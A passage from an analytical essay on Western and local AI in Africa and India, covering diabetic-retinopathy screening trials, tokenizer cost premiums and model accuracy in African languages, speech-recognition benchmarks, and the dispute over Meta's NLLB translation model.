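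That is an impressive result, though "every patient" means only 146 people. With a sample that small, the software could still fail to refer about 2% of such patients. The study also left out photographs the specialists could not agree on, which probably made the software look more accurate by removing some of the hardest cases. Most importantly, Brant and colleagues counted referrals, not how many patients reached a hospital, got treatment and kept their sight.

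They applied the rate in their sample to about 600,000 patients in the state of Tamil Nadu and estimated that the software has referred at least 22,200 people with advanced disease. But Google has described 600,000 as the number of screenings worldwide, so the Indian figure may be too high. Even half as many referrals would be a large benefit if most of the patients got treatment.

The biggest practical problem was unreadable photographs. The software could not grade 21% of patients' photographs for retinopathy, compared with 13% for the specialists. Among people over 60, it could not grade about a third. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils if none was clear. If that did not help, they referred the patient to an eye doctor. This takes more of patients' time and makes queues longer, but it avoids letting people with unreadable photographs think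 their eyes are healthy.

Indian companies are also building on the model. CRST Europe, an eye-surgery magazine, reports that Google has licensed it to Forus Health and AuroLab in India and Perceptra in Thailand. Together, the three companies aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. Forus, which already made one of the cameras used in Aravind's programme, uses the imported model as a component, much as Penda uses OpenAI's. But an Indian firm that sells its own screening model may find it hard to compete with one backed by Google.

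### From Singapore to Zambia and Indian homes

SELENA+, from the Singapore company EyRIS, is another successful transfer, though it is not Western-built. The Singapore Eye Research Institute helped develop it using half a million retinal images from people of many ethnicities, according to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use*. In a test in Zambia, it found 92% of the patients who needed a referral and correctly cleared 89% of the rest.

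The Zambian results helped SELENA+ get selected for a trial in the Kilimanjaro region of neighbouring Tanzania. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* reports that the researchers wanted software with regulatory approval, evidence from an African population, support for different cameras and the ability to work offline, and that only SELENA+ met all four conditions. According to *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*, installing the software remotely on a laptop took two to three hours, and the programme's photographer learned to use it in less than an hour.

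Another model from the same institute did much worse in India. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues, 2022) tested a version sold by the German company Zeiss on 11,199 people with diabetes in 20 parts of the country. Its developers had trained it on photographs of eyes with pupils widened by drops. In India, field workers with little training went house to house with handheld cameras and used no drops. The software caught only 72% of the eyes that needed a hospital visit because of disease or an unreadable photograph.

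This is dataset shift in the inputs. Results varied widely within India, and at two sites the software detected more than 90% of the eyes that needed a visit. The test was also somewhat unfair to the software, which got only one view of each eye while human graders could use several photographs. Still, a health programme that relied on the model's results from hospitals would have sent many people home by mistake.

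Training on local photographs seems to help. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model trained on pictures that Indian field workers took in the same way. It found 94% of eyes with disease that needed a referral and correctly cleared 96% of the others. The test data came from the same sites as the training data, so the model might do less well elsewhere. Its task was also not identical to the one in the Zeiss test, but the difference in results is large enough to make local photographs a promising remedy.

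### When the software cannot tell

Local data helped in eye screening, but only when it resembled the cases the model would be used on. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a face-recognition service, used by police in eight Indian states, whose makers retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars. Most of the stars were fair-skinned and conventionally attractive, so they were a poor sample of the people police might stop.

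Local testing is the more general safeguard because it can reveal a problem whatever the cause. The test of the Zeiss model found a weakness that had not shown up in its hospital results. The quarterly samples at Aravind could have caught a decline after a new camera or a software update. Uber says it tests its system too, but it does not publish the results, so drivers and outside researchers cannot use them.

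What happens after the software fails may be the more important difference between Aravind and Uber. Google's model could not read a fifth of the photographs, a far higher failure rate than Uber reported for its pilot, but the consequence was an appointment with an eye doctor. When Uber's software cannot match a selfie, the driver may lose a day's pay or more. Aravind also had specialists who could overrule the software, while Uber's drivers often struggled to reach anyone who could reopen an account. Uber told Bansal that drivers in Britain and the European Union can choose to have a person check their selfies instead of the software, but it mentioned no such choice for drivers in India.

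## What current language models cost and deliver in African languages

Penda Health's clinicians in Nairobi write their notes in English, so the trials of their AI assistant provide little evidence of how a similar model would perform in Swahili, Yoruba or Amharic. A service may cost more to run in those languages, because companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and the same passage can take more tokens than it would in English. The answers may also be worse. Cost and quality need separate evidence, since a model can be cheap to run in a language and still answer poorly in it.

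### How a tokenizer splits text

Before a language model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Companies charge for each token a customer sends or receives.

Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary by running a program over a large collection of text. The vocabulary starts with bytes, the small units in which a computer stores text. The program finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary has perhaps 200,000 pieces. If most of the collection is English, the program soon joins "t" and "h", then "th" and "e", so "the" becomes a single token.

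A tokenizer trained on text with little Amharic joins few Amharic sequences into single tokens. The greeting "selam" has three characters in the Ethiopic script, and a computer stores each of them as three bytes. A tokenizer that had learned no Amharic would need nine tokens for it, one for each byte. Customers cannot fix this by writing better prompts, because the developer sets the vocabulary before training the model.

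### The premium over English

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured the effect in 20 African languages with 11 tokenizers. The study uses two formulas:

tokens per word = tokens in the text / words in the text

premium = tokens per word in the language / tokens per word in English

Professional translators put the same sentences into each language, so differences in subject matter cannot explain the results. The main collection includes nineteen of the languages. For the twentieth, Nigerian Pidgin, Somide had only news articles, where its premium was just 1.03, presumably because most of its words come from English.

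GPT-5's tokenizer uses 1.22 tokens per word in English and 8.97 in Amharic, about 7.4 times as many. The median ratio to English for the 19 languages is 1.88. The highest is 8.9, for text in N'Ko, an alphabet that a Guinean writer invented in 1949 for a group of West African languages. Bambara, which belongs to that group, has a ratio of 1.98 when written in the Latin alphabet. The script therefore matters far more than whether the language is African. Hausa, at 1.35, does as well as Afrikaans, a close relative of Dutch.

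Newer tokenizers have cut some of these premiums sharply and left others alone:

| Language | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Llama 4 (Meta) | Gemma 4 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

Gemma 4 has the largest vocabulary of the 11, with about 262,000 pieces, but a large vocabulary helps with a script only if the developer includes that script. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the best tokenizer for N'Ko, with a premium of 5.96, although its vocabulary is little more than half the size of Gemma 4's. The Amharic premium therefore results from a choice that developers can reverse, and two large American companies have already removed most of it.

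Somide overstates what the premium means. The study describes it as how many times more tokens a speaker pays for "the same meaning", but the formula compares tokens per word, and words carry different amounts of meaning. The Zulu for "I love you" is one word, *ngiyakuthanda*. A Zulu translation usually has fewer words than the English original, which partly makes up for the extra tokens in each word. Somide acknowledges that word counts inflate the figures for such languages, and points out that measures based on characters and bytes rank the scripts in the same order, but that ranking doesn't show how large the gap is. Dividing the total number of tokens in the Zulu text by the total in the English text would have given the right figure.

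### A farm-advice service in Amharic

One of Somide's examples is a service that answers 500,000 messages a month from farmers. For each message, the model receives 1,000 words, including crop and weather data that the service adds to the farmer's question, and writes a 500-word answer. Somide assumes that GPT-5 costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

| | English | Amharic |
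|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per message | 1,220 | 8,970 |
| Output tokens per message | 610 | 4,485 |
| Cost per message | 0.9 cents | 6.7 cents |
| Cost per year (6 million messages) | about $55,000 | about $404,000 |

This calculation assumes that the Amharic text has as many words as the English. The Amharic text would probably have fewer, because Amharic verbs often include the subject and object. If it had a quarter fewer, the Amharic bill would be about $303,000, or 5.5 times the English one. Keeping the crop and weather data in English would also save money, but the saving would be limited because output costs four times as much as input and the farmer needs the answer in Amharic. With all the input in English and a 500-word answer in Amharic, the bill would still be about $287,000.

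If OpenAI halved its prices, the English service would cost about $27,000 and the Amharic one $202,000, leaving the ratio between them unchanged. Switching to a model with a different tokenizer changes both the cost and the ratio. At Somide's prices for Gemma 4, the Amharic service would cost about $16,000 a year, less than a third of the cost of the English service on GPT-5. The premium therefore matters much less to an Ethiopian developer who can use Gemma 4 than the headline figure suggests.

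Extra tokens also slow the answer and use up the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. By Somide's count, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic.

Exchange rates add to the cost, since the main American companies charge in dollars. The Nigerian naira fell from about 900 to the dollar in January 2024 to 1,360 in June 2026, so a bill for the same amount in dollars rose by 51% in naira. This raises costs for a Nigerian firm whether its customers write in Yoruba or English.

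### Cheap to process, poorly understood

Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the premiums for 15 languages and the accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. Amharic had by far the highest premium and an accuracy of 59% on three sets of questions. Wolof, spoken mainly in Senegal, had a premium of only 1.52 but an accuracy of just 37%. Swahili had a low premium and an accuracy of 74%.

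Somide's comparison between languages on a single model does not support the study's conclusion that developers can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without worrying about quality. A developer cannot change the tokenizer without changing the model, and the new model may be better or worse at Amharic for other reasons.

The amount of available text probably explains more of the difference in quality. Most African languages are low-resource, meaning there is little digital text or speech to train a model on. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the African research network Masakhane, found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb-2, a huge collection of web pages in languages other than English. Across 14 African languages, GPT-4o was generally better at identifying a text's topic in those with more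 pages in the collection.

### Swahili and Yoruba have nearly caught up

The newest models do far better, at least in the two sub-Saharan languages that companies test most often. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives its models' scores on translated multiple-choice exam questions as a percentage of their English scores. An earlier version of the page, on which Anthropic reported on its 2025 models, shows how fast the gap has closed:

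| Model | Year | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 2025 | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 89.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 2026 | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 99.2% | 98.5% |

Anthropic changed the test and the settings between the two versions, so results from the two years are only roughly comparable. But results in French improved by less than two percentage points between Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.2, while those in Yoruba improved by 18, and a change of test is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Even the small 2026 model does better in Yoruba than the large 2025 one. It still scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, which matters because a clinic or start-up may only be able to afford the small model.

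Outside testers also report high scores. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, another 2026 model, averages 93.2% on a shorter version of this test in 16 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. That average could still include a low score in one language.

These results are strong evidence that a model can understand written Yoruba, but weaker evidence that it can write good Yoruba, because the model only has to pick an answer. The questions also began as an English-language test, so a high score does not show that the model knows how a Nigerian court or clinic works.

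### The other languages

Tests that cover more African languages mostly use older models. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues built the best known, *AfroBench*, from 22 datasets in 64 African languages. GPT-4o averaged 59% on it.

Azime and colleagues published their report in October 2026, but its main comparison covers models only up to 2025. The comparison uses a shorter version of AfroBench, with seven tasks in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, averaged 67% in the African languages and 81% in English. The gap was small for recognising what a customer wants (84% against 88%) but large for mathematics (60% against 82%). A bank could therefore have used the model to send messages to the right department in many African languages, but a tutoring company had more reason to hesitate.

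The report also includes two versions of Google's Gemma of the same size, which gives a fairly direct comparison over time. Gemma 2, from 2024, scored 81% in English and 44% in the African languages. Gemma 3, from 2025, scored 80% and 53%, so the gap shrank by about ten percentage points in a year.

Some of the other scores are hard to believe. Llama 4 got only 11% on English questions where guessing should give about 25%. GPT-4.1 scored 74% on English reading comprehension, while a much smaller version of Gemma 2 scored 94%. Most likely, the scoring software failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format, so the gaps between languages are only approximate.

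*Where Are We?* (2025) introduced another test collection, Sahara, which is meant to cover a broader range of African languages. UBC NLP, a research group in Canada, keeps a leaderboard for it. Among models from 2025, GPT-4.1 scores 36, GPT-5 scores 50, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads with 56. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored a little lower than the version before.

The gap is therefore closing, but the best evidence comes from languages where it was already smallest. Anthropic's table does not include Wolof, and improvement in Yoruba does not guarantee improvement in Wolof. In another test that Azime and colleagues describe, GPT-4o often answered in English, or not at all, when prompted in Tigrinya, Oromo, Fon or Bambara.

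Azime and colleagues sort African languages by their readiness for AI safety tests, taking into account text, translation quality, speakers and government policy. They rate 15 as fully ready, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba; 10 as mostly ready; and 33 as emerging. They say the remaining languages, about 2,000, still need basic support. Models' safety training is less reliable in African languages than in English. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili.

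### Speech is harder than text

A farmer who cannot read needs a service that understands speech. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

A word error rate of 25% means roughly one mistake for every four words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% if the software adds enough words that nobody said.

*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested speech software on unscripted recordings such as interviews and podcasts. The table gives word error rates for three models. Sahara-v2, which is unrelated to the Sahara test collection, comes from the researchers' own company, Intron Health. Gemini 3 Flash is a Google model from late 2025. The third is one of the Omnilingual models, which Meta released in 2025 for anyone to download.

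| Language | Sahara-v2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Omnilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 7.1% | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | 6.6% | 16.5% | 10.4% |
| Amharic | 25.3% | 24.9% | 32.7% |
| Yoruba | 27.1% | 29.6% | 36.1% |
| Luganda | 39.3% | 31.5% | 42.2% |
| Average of 14 languages | 23.8% | 32.1% | 32.2% |

The models' performance in Swahili is good enough for many purposes. In Yoruba, even the best of the three models makes more than one mistake for every four words. A mistake in the name of a drug or a sum of money can matter more than several mistakes in other words.

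The results suggest that regional training data helps, but Intron's lead may be partly due to how the company ran the test. The researchers listened to the recordings on which their best-performing model did unusually badly and removed the faulty ones. If that model was Sahara-v2, as the averages suggest, faulty recordings that only its rivals did badly on would have stayed in. The researchers also chose a faster type of Omnilingual model over a more accurate one.

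In November, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory in Nairobi tested 52 freely available models, including both types, on 39 African languages (*PazaBench*, 2026). The largest Omnilingual model of the slower type had a median word error rate of 34%, compared with 39% for the faster type. Most of the other models were close to useless, with error rates near 100%.

Amharic, Arabic and Tamazight were among the worst-served languages. Muchai and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar script can matter more than a shortage of training data. However, their figures for each language are medians across all 52 models, 19 of which were trained only on English. Those models presumably write Latin letters whatever language is spoken, so they get almost every character of Amharic wrong. The differences between language families shrank slightly when Muchai and colleagues excluded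 these models.

Other evidence suggests that Amharic's script is not a great obstacle once a model has had suitable training. *WaxalNet* (2026) gave existing models further training in 19 African languages and measured errors by character instead of by word. The best model's error rate was 10.3% in Amharic, close to its average of 9.8%. Its error rate was much higher, at 23.5%, in Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana that uses Latin letters.

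A model that processes African text cheaply may still be unable to transcribe African speech. Gemma 4 had the lowest average premium in Somide's ranking, but its word error rate on Bible recordings was above 98% in both Ewe and Dagbani in *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026), a test for a health project in Ghana. Models made for each language had error rates of 61% and 75%, still far too high for health advice. The test used only 50 recordings from each collection, but a larger sample would be very unlikely to bring Gemma 4's error rate down to a usable level.

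Models also make more errors when people speak English with African accents. Awobade and colleagues cite earlier research in which error rates were below 5% on standard English tests but five to ten times as high for African speakers. Those results come from older models, so they are a poor guide to the size of the problem today. More recently, *AfriVox* (2026) found large differences in quality among the African languages that models officially support. It also found that further training a Chinese model on three Nigerian languages could cut word errors by up to 54%.

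### How users make up for a poor fit

People can work around some of these failures by rephrasing a question or checking an answer elsewhere. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) use the title of their paper, *Alignment Debt*, to mean the extra work users do when an AI system does not suit their circumstances. They surveyed 282 people in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria who used chatbots, mostly ChatGPT, and sorted their complaints into four types.

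About 52% of those whose answers fitted the scheme complained about language or culture, most often that the AI misunderstood their accent or language. Slow answers or the need for a stronger signal drew complaints from 43%, wrong or unsourced answers from 34%, and difficulty writing prompts from 14%. Many had more than one complaint.

About 85% of respondents checked the AI's answers elsewhere, usually on Google. The share was 92% among those who had complained about wrong or unsourced answers and 81% among the others. People with connection problems checked slightly less often than others, perhaps because checking also uses data, but the difference could be due to chance.

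The survey does not show how much of this work comes from a poor fit with Africa, because it had no comparison group in Europe or America, where people also complain about wrong answers and look things up. Oyemike and colleagues say that everyone they could classify had at least one of the four burdens, but this result was almost inevitable because they left out the 26 people whose answers fitted none of them.

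Oyemike and colleagues also had an unusual sample, recruited largely through social media; 95% were under 35 and 85% had at least some higher education. They argue that poorer and less educated users probably have a harder time. This is plausible for problems with internet connections and with languages other than English, but people who use AI every day also have more chances to notice its mistakes.

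### Too few people to judge the answers

Answers are harder to check on Google in a language with few web pages, and companies face a similar problem when they test a model. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that developers can now extend models to new languages faster than anyone can find people qualified to judge the results. Marivate is a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria and is also affiliated with the South African company Lelapa AI.

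Evaluating language models has become harder as their abilities have grown. When a program only had to label a review as positive or negative, a speaker of the language could mark the right answers once, and software could then score any number of models. A chatbot's advice to a pregnant woman in Wolof has no single right wording, so someone has to judge whether it is accurate, natural and suitable for her, which takes more than the ability to read Wolof.

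Testing lags behind the tools available in African languages. By Marivate's counts, at least 150 of Africa's 2,144 languages have some kind of speech recognition, but AfroBench covers only 64. Existing tests can also be faulty. Azime and colleagues attribute Gemini 2.0's fairly low translation score in Yoruba to known problems in the standard test texts, which other tests reuse. A developer could waste months trying to improve a model because a faulty test marked its correct answers wrong.

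Researchers sometimes use another model in place of human judges, which can introduce errors. In Intron's study, Awobade and colleagues had Gemini sort their recordings by subject, such as health or farming. When people checked a sample in six languages, only 42% of Gemini's labels were correct, so the study's error rates for particular subjects are not much use to someone planning a health or farming service.

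Marivate wants speakers of each language to help design the tests, own the data and be paid properly. His paper is a selective review that does not count the available evaluators, so it does not show whether there are too few qualified people or too little money to hire them. Intron found native speakers to transcribe recordings in seven languages by paying $10 to $50 an hour, which suggests that money is at least part of the problem, though transcribing speech is easier than judging medical advice.

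## Meta's translation model and African start-ups

In July 2022 Meta released No Language Left Behind (NLLB-200), a free model that translates between about 200 languages. Meta promised "high-quality results" in 55 African languages. Few outsiders can judge a translation into Twi or Tigrinya. Some of the people who are able to judge also make translation software for these languages, and they replied that Meta had overstated what the model could do and that the publicity was drawing money away from them. Their reply is the most direct published case for Birhane's claim that Western AI obstructs local products.

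Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru (2023) made this case in *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing*, presented at a workshop on machine learning in developing countries. Asmelash Teka Hadgu co-founded Lesan, a start-up that makes translation and speech software for languages of the Horn of Africa, including Amharic and Tigrinya. Paul Azunre belongs to Ghana NLP, which makes a translator called Khaya. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hadgu is a fellow. Hadgu and Azunre had the knowledge to find fault, but also a motive, because they were criticising a competitor.

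### Where the training sentences came from

A translation model learns from sentence pairs, which give the same sentence in two languages. English and French have an enormous supply of these pairs, but for many African languages the Bible is almost the only source. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta's team combined three kinds of pairs.

The first kind came from public collections, such as Bible translations, film subtitles, UN resolutions and small datasets from university researchers.

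Meta mined the second kind from the web. A program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers in any language. It then searches huge collections of web pages for, say, an Amharic and an English sentence whose numbers nearly match, and treats them as translations of each other. This produced more than 1.1 billion new sentence pairs in 148 languages, too many for anyone to read.

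For the third kind, Meta used back-translation. An earlier model translates an Amharic sentence from the web into English, and the two sentences become a pair. The English may be clumsy, but the Amharic, which the new model is trained to produce, was hopefully written by a person.

All this came to more than 18 billion pairs. The mined and machine-generated pairs helped most with translation into English. For the languages with the least data, they raised scores for translation into English by 18.6 points on a 100-point scale, but scores for translation from English into those languages rose by only 6.6 points.

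Meta also interviewed 44 speakers of 36 languages with little data, 12 of which are African. An Igbo speaker hoped that better translation would help people write more about their culture in Igbo. The interviews are some evidence against Birhane's view that engineers simply build in their own society's priorities, though most interviewees lived in the United States or Europe, and 17 worked in technology.

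### How BLEU works

The usual measure of a translation system is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the machine's wording matches a human translator's:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the machine translation that also appear in the human one, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. B is a penalty for leaving things out, and equals 1 unless the machine translation is shorter than the human one.

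Ravindran (2024), in *AI often mangles African languages*, describes a man who announced on Facebook that his wife had given birth. Facebook's English translation read "my prostitute gave birth". Suppose a human translates such a post as "my wife gave birth to a girl this morning", and the machine's version differs only in having "prostitute" instead of "wife". The machine's version matches 8 of 9 words, 6 of 8 two-word sequences, 5 of 7 three-word sequences and 4 of 6 four-word sequences, which gives it a BLEU score of 75. It would get the same score with "spouse". The sentence "this morning my wife had a baby girl" would score 0, because it shares no three-word sequence with the human version.

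Researchers pool the counts over hundreds of sentences, which evens out many such accidents. This makes BLEU useful for comparing two systems on the same test, but it is a poor way to compare translations into different languages. In a language with long words, such as Zulu, one wrong ending makes the whole word count as a miss. A score of 15 for translation into Twi is therefore not necessarily worse than a score of 30 for translation into English.

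### What Meta had measured

Meta's headline result was a 44% improvement on the previous best system. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024), a shorter, peer-reviewed account in *Nature*, gives the figures behind it. On a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, the average score rose from 16.7 to 24.0 across about 10,000 combinations of 101 languages. Nearly all of these combinations, such as Icelandic to Zulu, leave out English, and earlier systems handled them badly. The gain was 28% for translation from English and 24% for translation into it.

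Meta tested whether its translations were good, which a percentage gain does not show, by having people rate them from 1 to 5 on how well they kept the meaning. It counted an average above 4 as high quality. The raters covered a sample of 55 translation directions, such as English to Hausa, involving languages from all over the world, and 38 passed. Translating 55 African languages into and out of English takes 110 directions, so the raters cannot have checked more than half of what Meta was advertising.

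The research paper made more modest claims than the announcement, and it included findings and caveats that a donor would not have learned from the announcement alone. Costa-jussà and colleagues reported that Google Translate scored higher than NLLB when translating from English into low-resource languages (32.3 to 30.3) and lower in the other direction (35.9 to 41.3). They described NLLB as a research model that Meta had not released for production use, and said it was not meant for medical or legal texts.

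### Machine-made Amharic

Hadgu and colleagues began with the mined pairs. About half of the Amharic sentences, nearly 8 million, came with a web address. The eight largest sources supplied 1.58 million of them, about a tenth of all the mined Amharic. They say none of these eight sites publishes Amharic written by people. One is a Turkish news site and one is an American marketing site. The sites' owners had presumably run the pages through software such as Google Translate.

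The damage probably depends on the direction of translation, which the critique does not discuss. When the English is the original and the Amharic is a machine translation, a model learning to translate from Amharic trains on clumsy Amharic paired with sound English. This is much like back-translation, which Meta does on purpose. A model learning to translate into Amharic, however, learns to imitate machine translation. I therefore expect the harm mainly in translations into Amharic, but the critique did not test any.

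Another of its checks gave a fairly good result for Meta. Hadgu and colleagues ran the mined sentences through Lesan's language-identification software, which classified only 1.2% of the Amharic sentences, 2% of the Tigrinya and 3.2% of the Oromo as another language or as no language.

Meta's main test, FLORES-200, also had problems. It consists of English sentences that professional translators put into some 200 languages. Hadgu and colleagues noticed that Google Translate's English translations of some Amharic sentences matched the test's English word for word, and they printed five examples. People they had hired themselves had used Google Translate, and they suspected that the test's translators had too.

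A more direct check would be to translate the original English into Amharic with Google and compare the result with the test's Amharic. An exact match could also mean that Google had trained on the test, which was public. But the suspicion is reasonable, because Meta's team wrote that professional translators usually start from a machine translation and edit it. The team used this to explain why Google outscored NLLB in translating from English into several major languages. If they are right, the flaw made NLLB look worse next to Google Translate. It could also have hurt a small company like Lesan, whose software may use different but equally good words.

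The FLORES-200 test contains few African names. Hadgu and colleagues' sample includes Trafalgar Square, Harvard Law School and Turkish Airlines, but almost nothing from Ethiopia. Any test that uses the same sentences for 200 languages will have this problem. A model can therefore do well in Amharic without recognising an Ethiopian town or politician.

### Khaya, Google and NLLB on Twi

The critique's translation tests covered only Twi, which about nine million people speak, mostly in Ghana. NLLB offers a choice between "Akan", which Meta meant for the Asante dialect, and "Twi", which it meant for the Akuapem dialect. But both dialects are Twi, and both belong to the Akan people, so a Ghanaian cannot tell from the names which to choose.

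Hadgu and colleagues used a set of everyday sentences, mostly in Asante, and a set of news stories. These are the BLEU scores:

| | English to Twi, everyday | English to Twi, news | Twi to English, everyday | Twi to English, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khaya | 15.2 | 8.47 | 29.7 | 8.30 |
| Google Translate | 15.6 | 8.62 | 28.0 | 18.4 |
| NLLB, "Twi" label | 8.12 | 7.02 | 2.95 | 8.38 |
| NLLB, "Akan" label | 1.71 | 6.10 | 6.90 | 10.3 |

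NLLB did very badly on everyday speech. It had two labels for translating into Twi, and the better one scored about half as much as Khaya. The other, which Meta intended for Asante, scored 1.71 on sentences that were mostly in Asante. A score that low suggests a problem with the label or the spelling, not just weak translation, and a Twi speaker could probably have noticed it after reading a few sentences.

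The rest of the table is less favourable to Khaya, the local product. Google Translate matched Khaya on everyday speech and scored more than twice as high on news translated from Twi to English. Even NLLB beat Khaya on that news test, under both labels. Khaya's Twi-to-English score fell from 29.7 on everyday speech to 8.30 on news, so it too transferred poorly to a different kind of text.

Khaya's developers had also collected the everyday sentences. They do not say whether they trained Khaya on other sentences from the same collection, which would have given it an advantage. But Meta lists an English–Twi collection by Azunre among NLLB's training data, so NLLB may have had some advantage too, which would make its low scores harder to excuse.

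The test used a small version of NLLB, with 600 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while the full model has 54.5 billion. Hadgu and colleagues chose the small version because it is about the size of Google's compact translation models. It is also the one most people in Ghana could afford to run. Testing it is fair for deciding what to install, but not for judging Meta's claim, which was about the full model. The results are good evidence that Meta released a model that is poor at translating everyday Twi, but weak evidence about the other 54 African languages.

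### Did the publicity cost local firms money?

The claim about obstruction depends on what funders did. On this account, Meta announces that it has good translation for 55 African languages, investors and donors conclude that the problem is solved, and they stop supporting companies like Lesan, even if those companies have better software. Unlike most explanations of obstruction, this one could be true even if the foreign product were poor and had few users.

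The claim is plausible, but Hadgu and colleagues provide almost no evidence for it. They give no funding figures and name no investor or donor who withdrew. Early in the paper they state as fact that local organisations lose resources because of the hype, but in the conclusion they call reduced investment "one potential outcome". Hadgu repeated the charge at a UN conference on open science in 2025. In his slides, *Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI*, he accuses large technology companies of using openness as a marketing weapon to "siphon funding and resources", again without figures. One investor explaining on the record why they had turned Lesan down would be better evidence than the paper or the slides.

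Meta's effect is hard to separate from Google's. Google added Twi, Tigrinya and Oromo to Google Translate in May 2022, two months before Meta released NLLB. Google admitted that its translations in the new languages were still far worse than in the major ones, though Hadgu and colleagues complain that it did so only near the end of its announcement. An investor who lost interest in Khaya that summer might have been misled by Meta, or might have tried Google Translate, found it free and about as good as Khaya, and sensibly decided not to invest. The second case would still be obstruction in Birhane's sense, but it would have been caused by a competitive product rather than hype.

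Other evidence suggests there was no general collapse in support. Lelapa, the South African company that works on languages such as Zulu, raised $2.5 million from investors including Mozilla Ventures and Google's AI chief, according to *Lelapa brings AI talent back to Africa*. Lesan received favourable publicity in People of Color in Tech's *This AI Startup Is Better At Translating Ethiopian Languages Than Google* (2023), a year after NLLB came out. Lesan might still have raised more money without Meta's announcement. Testing this would require comparing funding before and after July 2022 for companies whose languages NLLB covered and companies whose languages it did not, and there may be too few companies for a clear answer.

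The publicity continued after the critique. In September 2024, during the week of the UN General Assembly, UNESCO, Meta and the AI company Hugging Face launched a public translator that runs on NLLB. AI Alliance's *UNESCO Language Translator* presents it as a way to help preserve Indigenous languages. Small language projects often depend on grants, and a UN agency's endorsement of the translator could easily impress funders.

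### The dispute over HornMT

In his slides, Hadgu also accused Meta of using *HornMT* as training data without crediting it. Hadgu, Gebremeskel and Aregawi (2022) had published *HornMT*, a set of matching sentences in languages of the Horn of Africa, including Amharic, Tigrinya, Oromo, Somali and Afar, shortly before NLLB came out. They intended it as a test for translation systems.

Meta's 2022 paper confirms the first part and contradicts the second, since it lists HornMT among the training data and cites Hadgu for it. The HornMT licence allows anyone to use the sentences for any purpose if they give credit, so training on them was probably legal. Hadgu also says that Meta used JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts, without a licence. JW300 is not in Meta's list, but the list covers only some of the main collections, so Meta may still have used it.

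Training a model on a test is a problem even when it is legal, because the model will then score too well on that test. HornMT can therefore no longer provide a fair comparison between NLLB and Lesan. Meta's researchers understood this danger, because they removed the sentences in the tests they used themselves from the training data. Training on HornMT therefore did not inflate their published scores, but Lesan lost a way to show customers and investors that its translations were better than Meta's.

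The *Nature* article appeared more than a year after the critique. Its main text does not respond to the Twi results or to the machine-made Amharic, and it repeats the 44% figure. It does add data on Wikipedia editors' use of NLLB. Four months after its release, NLLB was their third most used translation engine and accounted for 3.8% of the translated articles they published. Costa-jussà and colleagues also report that Wikipedia deleted only 0.13% of the articles translated with NLLB, the lowest share for any engine. These figures count against the idea that nobody needed NLLB, but they do not show that its African translations were good, because they cover all languages and editors can correct a translation before they publish it.

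### African models that start from NLLB

African researchers have also used NLLB to make their own models. One team working on Ge'ez, the ancient church language of Ethiopia and Eritrea, decided that starting from scratch would not work and trained NLLB further instead. A member of the team told AIhub that the full model needs at least four powerful graphics processors to run, and added, "I'm not sure we have that in our country". The team used the version with 600 million parameters, which had done so badly in Twi.

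In *AfriNLLB*, Moslem, Wassie and Abebe (2026) made that version smaller and faster. Two of them work in Ethiopia and one in Dublin. They collected public sentence pairs in ten African languages, plus some in Arabic and three European languages, and used software to filter them by language, match in meaning and quality. This removed nearly half of the Amharic pairs. They then trained NLLB on all the pairs that remained.

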